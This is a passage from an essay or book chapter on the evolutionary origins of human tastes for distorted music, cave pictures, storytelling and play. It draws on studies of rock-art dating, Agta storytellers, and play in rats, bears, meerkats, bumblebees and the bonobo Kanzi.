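The DarwinTunes experiment produced new loops for listeners whose tastes stayed much the same. Outside the laboratory, music also changes listeners' tastes. *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography*, which describes a worldwide collection of recordings, cites evidence that even infants prefer the metres of their own culture to unfamiliar ones. Growing up with a kind of music evidently makes people like it more, but they might still be satisfying an old liking for predictable sounds.

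Distorted guitar is a better candidate for a new taste. Frightened or furious animals force so much air through their vocal tracts that the sound breaks up into noise, and a baby's cry has the same harshness. Such sounds are hard to ignore. In an experiment Bryant and Smaldino describe, listeners found ten-second pieces more exciting and more unpleasant when the music became distorted halfway through. Yet guitarists who first got the sound from damaged speakers and overloaded amplifiers began to produce it deliberately, and by the early 1960s they could buy a pedal for it. Bryant and Smaldino think people learn to enjoy distortion much as they learn to enjoy chillies, which set off pain receptors.

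They suggest that one reason to learn is that outsiders won't. In their computer model, each musician belongs to one of two groups and receives a payoff of

*V* = e^(−*α*(*x* − *θ*)²) × e^(−*β*(*x* − *y*)²) + 1 − e^(−*γ*(*x* − *o*)²)

where *x* is the musician's own level of distortion, *θ* the level that works best for the music's purpose, *y* a partner's level and *o* the other group's average. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* set how much it matters to be near the best level, to match the partner and to differ from the other group. Musicians then tend to imitate whoever has the highest payoff.

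Suppose the other group plays at the best level, 0, and partners always match. A musician who also plays at 0 gets a payoff of 1. With *γ* at 0.05 and *α* at 0.02, a musician who plays at 4 gets 0.73 + 0.55 = 1.28, so it is better to play differently. If *α* is 0.06, the same musician gets 0.38 + 0.55 = 0.93, which is worse than playing at 0. In the simulations, the two groups likewise moved apart when *α* was 0.02 and converged when it was 0.06. The model assumes that people benefit from being different, so it is not evidence that they do, but it explains how a sound that most people dislike could become popular in one group.

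On this account, a metal fan's taste reduces to wanting excitement and belonging, which are old wants. It would count against this account if a listener with no group to belong to still sought out distortion and did not accept other exciting sounds as a substitute. Such people probably exist. Their taste would meet the conditions for a novel goal about as well as anything in music does, although a sceptic could still say they learned it while trying to belong.

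### What people give up for music

A musical tradition can last even when its performers cannot have children, and Italy's castrated singers are perhaps the clearest example. From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, surgeons there castrated boys so that they would keep their high voices for church choirs and the opera. The tradition lasted about three hundred years because audiences wanted to hear such voices and teachers kept training new boys.

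However, it is poor evidence of a new goal in the singers, because the boys had little say and many of their families hoped for money. Similar doubts apply to the Mẽbengokre of central Brazil, where women traditionally beat themselves during ritual wailing. The wailing may relieve their grief, or they may have little choice because it is traditional. Sacrifice is better evidence when a person could stop without losing income or friends, as with an amateur who practises the cello for an hour every night and never performs.

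### When genes follow culture

Savage and colleagues think that learned music-making changed which genes natural selection favoured, a process called gene–culture coevolution. For this to happen, music-making has to last, people who take to it readily have to leave more descendants, and their readiness has to be partly genetic.

The first condition is demanding. Suppose that a gene variant makes people keener to sing, and that each copy of it leaves 1 per cent more copies in the next generation than a copy of the alternative does. The ratio of the variant to the alternative then grows by 1 per cent per generation. For the variant to spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. That takes about 924 generations, or about 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. Singing is old enough for such a variant to have spread, but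 opera and the electric guitar are too recent, so any special liking for them must come from older likings or from learning.

The example of the Northern Aché suggests that traditions may often have disappeared before selection could have much effect on them. But genes can outlast a tradition. If our ancestors evolved a liking for lullabies, Aché babies presumably still have it, although their parents don't sing lullabies.

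## Cave pictures and storytelling

Archaeologists can look for when people began to make pictures because a painting can outlast its maker by tens of thousands of years. Songs disappear when people stop singing them, and the first stories are lost too, but researchers can study living storytellers and count how many children they have.

### The oldest pictures

In January 2026 a team of Indonesian and Australian researchers announced the oldest date so far for rock art, from a faint hand stencil in Liang Metanduno, a limestone cave on the Indonesian island of Muna, next to Sulawesi. To make a stencil, someone puts a hand against the wall and sprays pigment around it. According to Griffith University, which co-led the work, the stencil is at least 67,800 years old, and somebody later narrowed the fingers so that the hand looks like a claw. Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found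 discovered in Indonesia* mentions a second stencil nearby, from about 60,900 years ago.

A stencil records the outline of a real hand, so it takes much less skill than a drawing. The oldest known picture that somebody had to compose is in another Sulawesi cave, Leang Karampuang. It shows human-like figures with a pig and is at least 51,200 years old (Oktaviana, Joannes-Boyau and colleagues, 2024, *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago*).

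Pigments and patterns are older than either. Ancient Art Archive's *Questions About the World's Oldest Cave Art Dates* reports that people in Africa used red ochre, an iron-rich earth, more than 230,000 years ago, made paint 100,000 years ago and engraved abstract patterns 77,000 years ago. The paint and the engravings come from Blombos Cave in South Africa. These dates are more secure than the Indonesian ones because the African record is based on many sites and several dating methods.

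The Indonesian dates rest on one method. Water trickling down a cave wall leaves a crust of calcite, which contains a little uranium and almost no thorium. The uranium slowly decays into thorium, so the proportion of thorium shows how old the crust is, and a painting underneath must be at least as old. The danger is that water may later wash some of the uranium out. In a simplified case, the ratio of thorium's radioactivity to uranium's after *t* years is

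*R* = 1 − e^(−*λt*)

where *λ*, the decay rate of thorium-230, is about 0.00000917 per year. A crust that formed 40,000 years ago has an *R* of about 0.31. If water has recently removed a third of its uranium, *R* rises to 0.46, and the crust appears to be about 67,000 years old.

Water can wash uranium out of the mineral crust over a cave picture, which makes the crust look older than it is. To check for this, researchers date several layers of the same crust. Water coming from outside should remove the most uranium from the outermost layers, making them appear older than the layers beneath. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Rock art may be far older than modern humans in Sulawesi*, notes that the crust over the Muna stencils shows no such reversal. But the French rock-art researcher Georges Sauvet argued in March 2026 that water could affect every layer equally, so that they would all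 look too old but still be in the right order. He told Live Science, for *Scientists claimed the world's oldest rock art is 67,800 years old*, that uranium–thorium dates are not acceptable without a second method to check them.

Dates from the cave of Nerja in Spain show why he is worried. *The nature and chronology of human occupation at the Galerías Bajas*, a study of a different Spanish cave, describes a crust at Nerja that uranium–thorium dating found to be at least 55,848 years old. Radiocarbon dating of the same sample gave an age between 27,491 and 33,769 years. Either figure could be wrong, since contamination can distort the results of both methods.

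The Indonesian team replies that it maps the uranium with a laser before choosing where to sample, and that leaching would produce scattered results. Ancient Art Archive adds that many caves on Sulawesi have given very old dates over years of fieldwork, whereas leaching should be local and sporadic. The dates from many caves make it likely that people on Sulawesi were painting very early, but they give less support to the exact age of a single stencil.

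### Whose hands?

The Griffith team thinks that members of our own species made the Muna stencils on their way to Australia. Hawks thinks the artists could equally well have been Denisovans, extinct relatives of the Neanderthals. Stone tools at a site in south-western Sulawesi did not change until about 40,000 years ago, and he would expect newcomers who brought the art to have brought new tools too.

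A similar dispute concerns Maltravieso cave in western Spain. Standish, Pettitt and colleagues (2025), in *The age of hand stencils in Maltravieso cave (Extremadura, Spain)*, dated 22 samples of crust from the cave. The oldest sample over one stencil gave a minimum age of 66,700 years. That is more than 20,000 years before any convincing sign of modern humans in the region, so the team credits Neanderthals with making the stencil.

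Other samples over the same stencil gave ages from about 14,700 to 55,200 years. These do not contradict the oldest date, because crusts can form at any time after the painting. But when the team resampled the spot that gave the oldest date, the oldest new sample was only 46,600 years old. That sample included some surrounding calcite, which may have lowered its measured age, but 46,600 years is only slightly too old for a modern human to have made the stencil. Critics suspect leaching here as well.

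Standish and colleagues assume, until someone finds evidence against it, that Neanderthals made stencils and marks but only modern humans drew animals and people. Even if they are wrong about Maltravieso, pictures of things seem to have come later than marks.

### A late start for an instinct

The record of early pictures has large gaps. Drawings on sand, bark or skin do not last, and archaeologists can overlook pictures that do survive. Kovac (2026), in *For 100 years, scientists thought these red markings were natural*, reports that red lines in a Welsh cave are now thought to have been made by people about 17,000 years ago, which makes them the oldest known cave art in Britain. The oldest surviving picture therefore shows only that people were making pictures by then.

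Even so, the delay is long. Verpooten and Nelissen (2010), in *Sensory exploitation and cultural transmission*, point out that people had modern bodies by 160,000 to 200,000 years ago, but figurative images, which look like the things they represent, appear consistently only from about 45,000 years ago. The Karampuang scene has since moved the start back by at least 6,000 years, but most of the gap remains.

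If people had an instinct for making pictures, we would expect to find pictures wherever early humans lived among suitable rocks. The ability to draw is probably much older than the habit. People in every living population can learn to draw, so the argument that musicality is at least 135,000 years old also applies to the ability to draw. If people then went another 80,000 years without making pictures, drawing is more like reading than like walking. But older pictures may have perished, and one well-dated find could shorten the delay considerably.

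Making geometric patterns is a better candidate for an instinct than making figurative images. Verpooten and Nelissen cite Derek Hodgson, who studies prehistoric art and observed that every culture known to make figurative images also makes geometric ones, but some cultures make only geometric ones. Children also draw abstract shapes before they draw recognisable things.

### Making things special

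Ellen Dissanayake, an American scholar who has written about the evolution of art since the 1980s, avoids the problem of the late start by not treating pictures as the main case. She argues that humans evolved a tendency to make ordinary things special, such as a body, a tool or a movement, by decorating, repeating or exaggerating them. People do this most on important occasions, such as births, hunts and funerals. Dissanayake thinks that the ceremonies on these occasions calmed and united people, and that groups that put more effort into them did better as a result.

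On this account, cave painting is a late form of a practice that may have begun with people putting ochre on their skin. The theory explains why so much early art has no obvious practical use and why people put effort into making it. But it covers so much, from poetry to wedding cakes, that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. It also doesn't specifically explain why people would want pictures of animals.

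Maltravieso provides a small test of the claim that cave pictures united groups. The oldest dated stencil there is on a panel under an overhang, about a metre above today's floor, where visitors would hardly have noticed it. Standish and colleagues think making it was a private act, closer to ritual than to communication. Somebody evidently thought the place was special, but a picture that few people saw can't have done much to unite a group or attract a mate.

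### An art instinct

The philosopher Denis Dutton argued in *The Art Instinct* (2009) that natural selection gave people a taste for art, chiefly because artistic skill attracted mates. Matthen, in *Critical Notice of Denis Dutton, The Art Instinct*, agrees that art is not merely a by-product but rejects the emphasis on courtship. Dutton treats art as a luxury that only a fit person has the resources to produce. Matthen replies that rich patrons, not the artists, usually pay for expensive art. He also thinks Dutton's theory makes doubtful predictions, for example that artistic people tend to be good-looking and resistant to disease.

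Matthen proposes instead that art benefits groups. In a group that divides its work, a few people can make art while others provide their food, so the artists do not need extra mates to make up for lost time. However, he does not explain how art helps the group, and foraging societies have few full-time specialists. He relies on the principle that biologists should assume natural selection produced any universal trait until they have reason to think otherwise. Gould and Lewontin criticized this principle, and Prum starts from a different assumption about ornaments. With so little evidence, the conclusion depends mostly on the starting assumption.

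Dutton imagines a pill that produces exactly the feeling a listener gets from Brahms's Fourth Symphony, and asks whether anybody would take it to save the price of a ticket. He thinks not, because people want the symphony as well as the feeling. Matthen agrees, and adds that part of the interest lies in noticing how the music produces its effect. If they are right, people want works of art for their own sake, which is the first condition for a novel goal. This would not show that the want is new, because most people would also turn down a pill that replaced the pleasure of dinner, and the desire for food is old.

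### Gull chicks and painted lions

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on their parent's yellow bill. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues showed chicks a series of models and counted the pecks. The chicks pecked more often at a thin red rod with white bands near the tip than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, because it triggers a response more strongly than the natural object for which the response evolved. The chicks respond to a few features, such as redness, thinness and contrast, which are stronger in the rod than in a real bill. Natural selection did not prevent this mistake, because chicks in the wild never encounter the rod.

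Pictures may work in a similar way. Biologists use the idea of sensory exploitation to explain some courtship displays, and Verpooten and Nelissen apply it to images. Their main example is the mouth-brooding cichlids, a group of African fish. The female lays her eggs and immediately gathers them into her mouth, and any egg she misses is lost. Males of many species have yellow spots on the anal fin that look like eggs. The female tries to pick these up and takes in sperm that fertilises the eggs in her mouth. The spots are in effect flat pictures of eggs, and they work because she would risk losing an egg if she ignored anything that looks like one.

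People are similarly quick to see faces. It was worse for our ancestors to overlook a face than to see one in a cloud, so the brain accepts even a rough likeness. Large animals mattered to them as both food and threats. A painted lion therefore attracts some of the attention that evolved for real lions, although viewers, unlike the fish, know they are looking at a picture.

This theory does not require an instinct to draw. Verpooten and Nelissen think picture-making could spread as a learned tradition as long as it did not take too much time and energy. The tradition would have needed a population large enough to maintain difficult skills, which might explain why it appeared late. The Northern Aché show how easily a small population can lose a practice.

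The theory fits the animals in caves well, but other early images less well. Many prehistoric figurines of women have large breasts and bellies but hardly any face. One can reply that people evolved to notice breasts and bellies too, but as with Pinker's list of faculties for music, the theory would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict beforehand which images people would make. It also does more to explain why people look at pictures than why they make them. A painter may want attention or money from viewers, but many people draw in notebooks they never show to anyone.

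The philosopher Stephen Davies doubts that one explanation fits all of art. In *The Artful Species* (2012), he examined the arguments that art is an adaptation, a by-product or a cultural invention, and found none of them conclusive. Different arts may have different origins, and an art's function may have changed over time. His caution makes sense even within the visual arts, where a liking for patterns may be much older than drawing animals.

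The most likely of the four answers for pictures of things is that the pleasure they give is a by-product. People already had reasons to notice faces and animals, and some discovered how to produce the same response with pigment. The wish to make a picture that nobody else will see is a better candidate for a new goal, but it could also come from an older pleasure in practising a skill.

### Storytellers among the Agta

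The evidence about stories comes from living people. Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, heard four stories from three elders of the Agta, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering in the north-eastern Philippines. In one, the sun and the moon fight over who should light the sky. The moon, who is female, proves as strong as the sun, and they agree that the sun will shine by day and the moon by night. The team thinks this story promotes equality between the sexes. It also classified 89 stories from seven foraging societies, and about 70 per cent of them concerned how people should behave towards one another.

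To measure skill, the team asked 297 people in 18 camps to name as many of the best storytellers in their camp as they liked. The team counted anyone with more nominations than the camp average as skilled, which was 125 of the 324 people assessed. This measures reputation rather than performance, but the Agta seem to be good judges of one another. In a camp with enough records to check, men with a better reputation for fishing caught more fish.

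The team then measured cooperation with a game. Each of 290 adults saw photographs of up to ten campmates and received one token per photograph. A token was worth 125 grams of rice, about enough for a meal, and the player decided privately whether to keep it or give it to someone in the photographs. On average, players kept 63 per cent of their tokens. They gave away more in camps with more nominations for storytelling. If the average person had nominations from 11 per cent of the camp instead of 10 per cent, players gave away about 2.2 percentage points more of their rice.

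Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that storytellers spread the habit of sharing. But the number of nominations may depend on the people making them. In some camps everybody named at least one good storyteller, while in another more than 60 per cent of people named nobody. People who share more rice may also be quicker to praise others. Or people in a friendly camp may spend more evenings telling stories. These possibilities are hard to separate with only 18 camps.

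Storytellers were also popular. The team asked 291 people to choose up to five people they would most like to live with. After allowing for kinship, distance and other reputations, the team found that the odds of a given campmate choosing someone were 1.95 times as high if that person was a skilled storyteller. A reputation for fishing multiplied the odds by 1.5. For example, someone with a 10 per cent chance of being chosen by a campmate would have about an 18 per cent chance as a skilled storyteller. It is striking that people who share their food seemed to care more about a neighbour's stories than about his fishing.

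Skilled storytellers had on average 0.53 more living children than other people of the same age and sex in the same camp. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.96, so the real difference could be small or close to one child. The storytellers also received more rice in the game, which suggests one way their skill could help them raise children.

We would expect these correlations if storytelling wins people help that keeps their children alive, but also if clever, healthy or well-liked people tell better stories and raise more children for reasons other than their storytelling. Having many children could also make people better storytellers by giving them more practice. The comparison of family sizes did not adjust for other skills, so it cannot rule out these alternatives.

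Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are largely correlational. They suggest following camps as storytellers join and leave, or having some people hear a story about cooperation before they play a game. A positive result would show that stories make people more generous. To show that people evolved to want stories, researchers would need evidence about that desire. The Agta study measured how well people told stories, not how much anyone enjoyed telling or hearing them.

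### Why listen to things that never happened?

Listening to a true story can be useful because someone who hears how a neighbour met a crocodile learns something about crocodiles and about the neighbour. Fiction is harder to explain, because an animal that acted on false information would usually do worse than one that ignored it.

Tooby and Cosmides once regarded the arts as side effects, but changed their minds in a 2001 essay, *Does Beauty Build Adapted Minds?* They argue that many of the brain's systems need experience to organise them before they work well. A child who waited for a real murder or betrayal to learn how to respond would learn late and at great risk. Fiction lets people practise such responses, while a separate system keeps them from mistaking the imagined events for facts. On this view, people enjoy stories because ancestors who enjoyed them ended up with better-prepared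 minds, though the pleasure itself feels like entertainment.

The literary scholar Joseph Carroll goes further in the National Humanities Center's *The Adaptive Function of Literature and the Other Arts*. He argues that other animals can rely largely on instinct, but humans are intelligent enough to imagine a bewildering number of things they might do. In his view, stories and other arts help them decide what matters. He concludes that the desire for art is a "primary and irreducible human need", as distinct as hunger. If he is right, selection favoured the desire for art, which makes it a proxy goal.

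Carroll's evidence is that the arts are universal, that children take to them without being made to, and that people have special aptitudes for them. But by-products can be universal too, and people may follow stories with the same aptitudes they use to follow gossip. Supporters of both theories have yet to show that people who grow up with less fiction respond worse to real events, and that poverty or neglect doesn't explain the difference.

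Pinker thinks that fiction, like music, is mostly a technology for producing pleasure. Readers can enjoy a love affair or a victory without having either. But he allows that stories may also provide plans for dealing with practical problems, as a chess player learns from other people's games. His disagreement with Tooby and Cosmides is therefore narrower here than over music. They can agree that people learn from fiction, but they dispute whether this benefit shaped the human appetite for it or whether people learn from novels only because they were already interested in other people.

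In *Why Imaginary Worlds?* (2022), Edgar Dubourg and Nicolas Baumard ask why so many people enjoy invented places, such as Tolkien's Middle-earth, with maps and histories that the plot doesn't need. They propose that these places appeal to a taste for exploration that evolved because unfamiliar land may contain food, water or shelter. Exploring is most worthwhile for young people, who have time to use what they find, and for those well enough off to take risks. Imaginary worlds should therefore appeal most to people who are young, curious or prosperous, and should have become more popular as societies grew richer.

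These predictions are useful because they could be false, but they do not separate exploration very well from other explanations. Curious people tend to like unusual art of many kinds, and richer societies have more books and films about everything. A better test would compare two stories that are equally unfamiliar and well written, only one of which has a world to explore.

Different kinds of story probably have different explanations. The wish to hear what other people have done seems to be a working proxy, since it still helps people choose friends and avoid trouble. Invented stories most likely appeal to the same interest, which would make the pleasure they give a by-product, unless Tooby and Cosmides are right that selection favoured it for the practice that stories provide. Imaginary worlds seem to offer a new way to satisfy an old taste for exploring. Some of Tolkien's readers also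 learn the grammar of his invented languages. That is harder to describe as exploring, but they may do it because they like puzzles or the company of other enthusiasts.

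## Play in rats, bees, bears and apes

The idea that people enjoy stories because stories prepare them for real events resembles a much older idea about why young animals play. The older idea is easier to test because researchers can count how often an animal plays and then follow it until it breeds or dies. They can even prevent laboratory rats from playing.

### What counts as play

According to *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, researchers for decades identified play by whether an animal seemed to be having fun. The American psychologist Gordon Burghardt instead proposed five criteria, quoted in *Object Play as a Positive Emotional State Indicator for Farmed Spotted Paca*: the behaviour does not fully serve its usual function in the setting where it happens; it is voluntary or rewarding; it differs from the normal, functional behaviour in form or in the age at which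 the animal does it; it is repeated, but not in exactly the same way each time; and it starts when the animal is healthy and relaxed.

A well-fed kitten chasing a ball of wool meets all five criteria, but a caged tiger pacing up and down does not, because it keeps repeating the same movements and is probably under stress. None of the criteria requires that play be useless in the long run, so calling something play leaves open what it is for.

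Play uses energy and can lead to injury, and an animal absorbed in it may not notice a predator. The zoologist Lynda Sharpe spent eight years watching wild meerkats, a kind of mongoose, in the Kalahari Desert. Her article *Meerkats At Play* (Natural History, 2007) describes how, when an eagle appeared, two pups playing at the foot of a dune had to run much further to the burrow than the rest of the group. Energy matters because pups that outgrow their siblings become better foragers and are more likely to breed. When Sharpe and her colleagues gave some meerkats extra food, those animals played more than twice as often, which suggests that hungry meerkats cut back on play.

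### Leftover energy, practice and surprises

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that animals play when they have energy to spare. The fed meerkats fit his theory, and so do brown bears in British Columbia. Clapham and Kitchin's *Social play in wild brown bears of varying age-sex class* describes the bears playing in 2014, during a salmon run about 60 per cent larger than the ten-year average. But captive otters juggle stones more when they are hungry. Spencer's theory also explains when animals play better than it explains why they don't use the spare energy to grow.

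The German philosopher Karl Groos argued in the 1890s that young animals play to practise what they will need as adults. Lion cubs stalk and pounce, and antelope fawns gallop, as Groos would expect. If he was right, animals that play-fight more should become better fighters.

Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed in *Mammalian Play* (2001) that play is training for the unexpected. A playing animal deliberately gets into awkward positions and learns to recover its balance and stay calm when something goes wrong. This would explain self-handicapping, in which a stronger animal gives up its advantage. Clapham and Kitchin saw a 13-year-old female bear roll on the ground in front of a three-year-old male and paw at his face, which would put her at a disadvantage in a real fight. On this theory, play should improve an animal's response to surprises more than its skill at any particular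 movement.

Sharpe counts more than thirty proposed benefits of play, so it is easy to find one that fits any given observation.

### Meerkats that gained nothing from playing

Sharpe tested two of the theories on 45 meerkat pups from eight litters. She drew coloured rings on their tails, the only part she could reliably see when they wrestled in a heap, and recorded how much each pup played. In the best-known litter, Mimi played twice as often as her brother Bandit.

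In 2005 Sharpe reported that meerkat pups that play-fought more did not become better at real fighting, and were no more likely to win the fights that decide which meerkat becomes dominant and breeds. This is evidence against Groos's theory that play is practice for adult skills, at least for meerkats.

Play did not bring the animals closer together either. Pups that had just played together were as likely as any others to attack each other over food within the next ten minutes. The animals that played most did no more babysitting than the others and stayed no longer with the group. When young adults left to start new groups, they did not leave with their favourite playmates. Animals can evidently have fun together without forming a lasting bond, which is a reason to be cautious about the theory that people bond through the pleasure of making music.

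These results do not show that play is useless to meerkats, because Sharpe could compare only pups that played a lot with pups that played less. If a little play is enough to bring the full benefit, Bandit and Mimi benefited equally. Sharpe thought a controlled experiment was impossible because nobody could stop young mammals from playing without disrupting the rest of their lives.

### Rats behind a barrier

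Experimenters used to keep young rats alone to stop them from playing. The rats grew up with social and emotional problems, but the lack of play may not have been the cause, because isolation also deprives a young rat of all other company and is stressful.

Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023), in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, used a better method: they divided a cage with a clear plastic sheet and put one rat on each side. The sheet had 98 holes, each 1.5 centimetres wide, so the rats could see, hear, smell and touch each other but not wrestle. Some pairs lived this way from 26 to 40 days of age and others from 21 to 45 days, which covers the period when rats play most. All then returned to ordinary cages. The experiments used 196 rats.

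As adults, males that had lived behind the barrier showed less sexual behaviour than males that had played. They were also more aggressive and spent more time near unfamiliar rats. Females showed none of these differences. The barrier had no effect on anxiety, memory for objects or recognition of other rats, so it had not simply damaged development in general. In another experiment, young rats could free a cagemate from a box into which cold water was dripping. Both males and females did worse at this if they were living behind a barrier at the time.

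The effect on sex is a harm that natural selection would act on if it also occurs in the wild. The males that had missed play-fighting attacked more, which does not fit well with the idea that play-fighting is practice for fighting. It makes more sense if rats learn restraint from play. A rat that always wins soon has an unwilling partner, so it must sometimes let the other rat gain the advantage. The review *Play fighting and the development of the social brain* (2023) concludes from such work that play-fighting improves skills that rats can use in many situations, rather than training specific movements.

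The Canadian neuroscientist Sergio Pellis and his colleagues have looked for the effects of play in the brain. Pellis, Williams and Pellis (2017), in *Adult-Juvenile Play Fighting in Rats*, explain that the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain that helps an animal control its behaviour, develops differently in rats reared with playful companions of their own age than in rats reared with an adult, which plays less. But living with an adult may also be stressful, so Stark, Brinkman and colleagues (2022), in *Atypical play experiences in the juvenile period*, paired young rats of a playful strain with companions of the same age from a strain that plays little. In rats with playful partners, the cells of the prefrontal cortex lost more of the branches that receive signals. This pruning is a normal part of growing up, and play affected it in both sexes.

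It is less clear what the pruning does for a rat, and why play should affect females' brains when Marquardt's team found so little lasting effect on their behaviour. The effects also vary between experiments. *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, a study of a gene linked to autism and schizophrenia, reports that three weeks of isolation at the age when rats play most had only modest effects on behaviour.

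Deprivation experiments also cannot show that play evolved to assist development. If young rats have always played, their brains may have come to depend on play even if it first evolved for another reason.

### Bears that lived longer

Robert and Johanna Fagen looked for a link between play and survival in wild animals. The National Institute for Play describes a ten-year study of brown bears on Admiralty Island in Alaska that linked the bears' play to their long-term survival. Clapham and Kitchin report that the link held both for cubs still with their mothers and for young bears that had recently left them.

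If play helps a cub survive its first years, the benefit comes much sooner than Groos supposed. The Fagens suggested that play makes bears less stressed by one another's company, which would be useful where normally solitary animals have to fish a few metres apart. Another possible explanation is that healthy cubs both play more and survive better. The Fagens found that the cubs' condition, the supply of salmon and differences between mothers did not account for the link between play and survival. However, observers judging a wild cub's health from a distance can easily miss an infection or a weak heart. The study is the best evidence that play is associated with survival in the wild, but it can't show that play was the cause.

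### Playing for the sake of playing

There is good evidence that animals want to play, whatever play is for. In 2019 Annika Reinhold, Michael Brecht and their colleagues in Berlin reported that they had taught rats to play hide-and-seek with a person. The six adolescent rats played in a 300-square-foot room with boxes and other obstacles (Labroots, *Rats play hide-and-seek, and jump for joy when they win*, 2019). The experimenter never rewarded them with food. When a rat found her, or she found it, she tickled it and let it chase her hand.

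All six rats learned to seek and five also learned to hide. They called often while seeking and kept quiet while hiding, and they preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones as hiding places. A rat that had just been found often ran off and hid again, which put off the tickling and prolonged the game. This suggests that the rats had not merely learned which actions led to tickling, and even if they were working for the tickling, that is a kind of play too. Brecht, quoted in NeuroCure's *Rats play hide and seek*, assumes that rats are good at the game because it lets them practise something that mattered in their evolution. This is plausible for an animal with so many predators, but the experiment did not test it.

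Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray*, looked for the part of the brain responsible for playfulness and ticklishness. In four rats, they injected a drug that silences nerve cells into the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain well below the cortex. The rats then made fewer of the high-pitched calls that rats make when enjoying themselves, and were less keen to chase the experimenter's hand. They could still call, and did when the experimenter tickled their bellies, which is the strongest kind of tickling.

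The team also recorded from 85 cells in five rats. A tickled rat feels strong touch and moves little, while a rat chasing a hand runs about without being touched. A cell that responds strongly to both tickling and chasing is therefore more likely to be involved in playfulness than in touch or movement. The team found 16 such cells, mostly in the side columns of the region. These cells responded less when the rats were on a high, brightly lit platform, where rats feel unsafe and stop playing. Three rats played less with other rats when the team used light to switch off their side columns.

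The samples were small, and the region also helps to control attack, escape and most other instinctive behaviour. The circuit is dedicated to play only in that some of its cells respond strongly to play and tickling, and rats play less without it. Even so, this is better evidence of an inherited mechanism than the existence of brain areas that respond to song, which experience could have produced. Rats play without training, and they still play after surgeons remove the cortex. *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* adds that rats need the cortex mainly to adjust their play to a particular partner.

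### Bumblebees with wooden balls

In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Hiruni Samadi Galpayage Dona, Lars Chittka and their colleagues let 45 bumblebees walk from their nest to a feeding area along a clear path. Small wooden balls lay on either side, and the bees could reach them only by leaving the path. Many left it to roll the balls, each between one and 117 times, although rolling them brought no food and did not clear the way. Younger bees rolled balls more than older ones, much as young mammals play more than adults.

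In a second experiment, 42 other bees could enter two chambers of different colours, only one of which ever contained balls. When the bees later had to choose between the two colours with no balls present, they preferred the colour of the chamber that had contained them. This suggests that rolling balls was rewarding, which is the hardest of Burghardt's criteria to check in an insect.

Ball-rolling does not show that bees have fun in the way people do. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* describes other experiments in which bees responded more positively to an ambiguous signal after an unexpected reward, so they may have something like moods. But bees handle flowers and move things around the nest as part of their work, and ball-rolling might be the same behaviour misdirected at an unusual object. If it is play, it probably evolved separately from play in mammals, since the common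 ancestor of bees and rats lived more than 500 million years ago. That would suggest that play is useful to many kinds of animal, though nobody knows how it helps bees.

### Kanzi and the invisible juice

Children often play with imaginary things, such as tea in an empty cup. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested whether an ape could follow this kind of pretence. Kanzi, who died in 2025 at the age of 44, had learned to communicate with people by pointing to symbols.

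Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* describes how an experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty transparent cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. According to the newsletter Capybara Dispatch, Kanzi chose the right cup 34 times out of 50, which random guessing would achieve less than 1 per cent of the time. When offered a choice between real and pretend juice, he took the real juice 14 times out of 18, so he apparently did not believe that the empty cup contained any. He also did better than chance with imaginary grapes.

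The biologist Daniel Povinelli objects that Kanzi may just have recognised which cup the experimenter had left alone. Bastos and Krupenye think their three experiments rule out the main alternatives, and conclude that the common ancestor of apes and humans 6 to 9 million years ago could probably imagine pretend objects. That is a lot to conclude from one ape with an exceptional upbringing. The psychologist Paul Harris, quoted in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, points out that two-year-olds routinely invent such pretence, whereas Kanzi only followed other people's.

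The experiments tested what Kanzi could understand by having him answer questions, so they are weak evidence of whether he wanted to pretend. An earlier incident is more suggestive. When Bastos first met him, he pointed to the symbols for "chase" and "tickle" and to her and another scientist. The two scientists pretended to chase and tickle each other, and he seemed delighted. Observers have also reported wild female chimpanzees cradling sticks like babies, and a captive chimpanzee dragging an invisible object along the floor the way he usually dragged his blocks. If apes do this for fun, the pleasure people take in imaginary events may be older than language.

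### A want without a known purpose

Biologists know what the desire for sweetness was for, but they know much more about the desire to play than about its purpose. Rats play without food rewards or training, and particular cells in the midbrain are involved. Rats that Marquardt's team had kept from playing were still eager to play when they got the chance. Animals may even choose play over food. ABC News' *Fun and Play Are Key to Survival for Bears, Dogs, Humans, Birds* (2012) mentions a hungry polar bear that played with a chained sled dog instead of eating it, although it is unclear how hungry the bear was.

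Selection probably shaped play itself, at least in the many animals that have special signals for it. Dogs bow before a mock attack, and bears at play make no sound and hold their faces in particular ways. Play could instead be a by-product of brain systems for hunting and fighting that start working before young animals need them, but that doesn't easily explain signals that would be pointless in a real hunt or fight. Play also has drawbacks, and a habit with drawbacks and no benefit should have become rarer.

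The desire to play is therefore most likely a proxy goal. It is a better candidate than anything in art or music for an evolved drive whose purpose the player does not know. A young rat wants to wrestle whether or not wrestling will make it a better mate two months later. The benefit that led play to evolve may also differ between species: restraint in rats, tolerance of neighbours in bears, and something still unidentified in meerkats. Better evidence would come from rearing rats with and without a barrier, releasing them into large outdoor enclosures and counting their offspring. That experiment would still not explain why people play games whose rules they have made up.

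## Games and the goals people invent for them

A child crossing a tiled hall may decide to hop only on the white tiles. Walking would be faster, and touching a black tile does no harm, but she may still start over if she touches one. Her wish to play may well have evolved as long ago as a young rat's wish to wrestle, but she invented the goal of avoiding black tiles herself, and made it harder than it needed to be.

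### Obstacles on purpose

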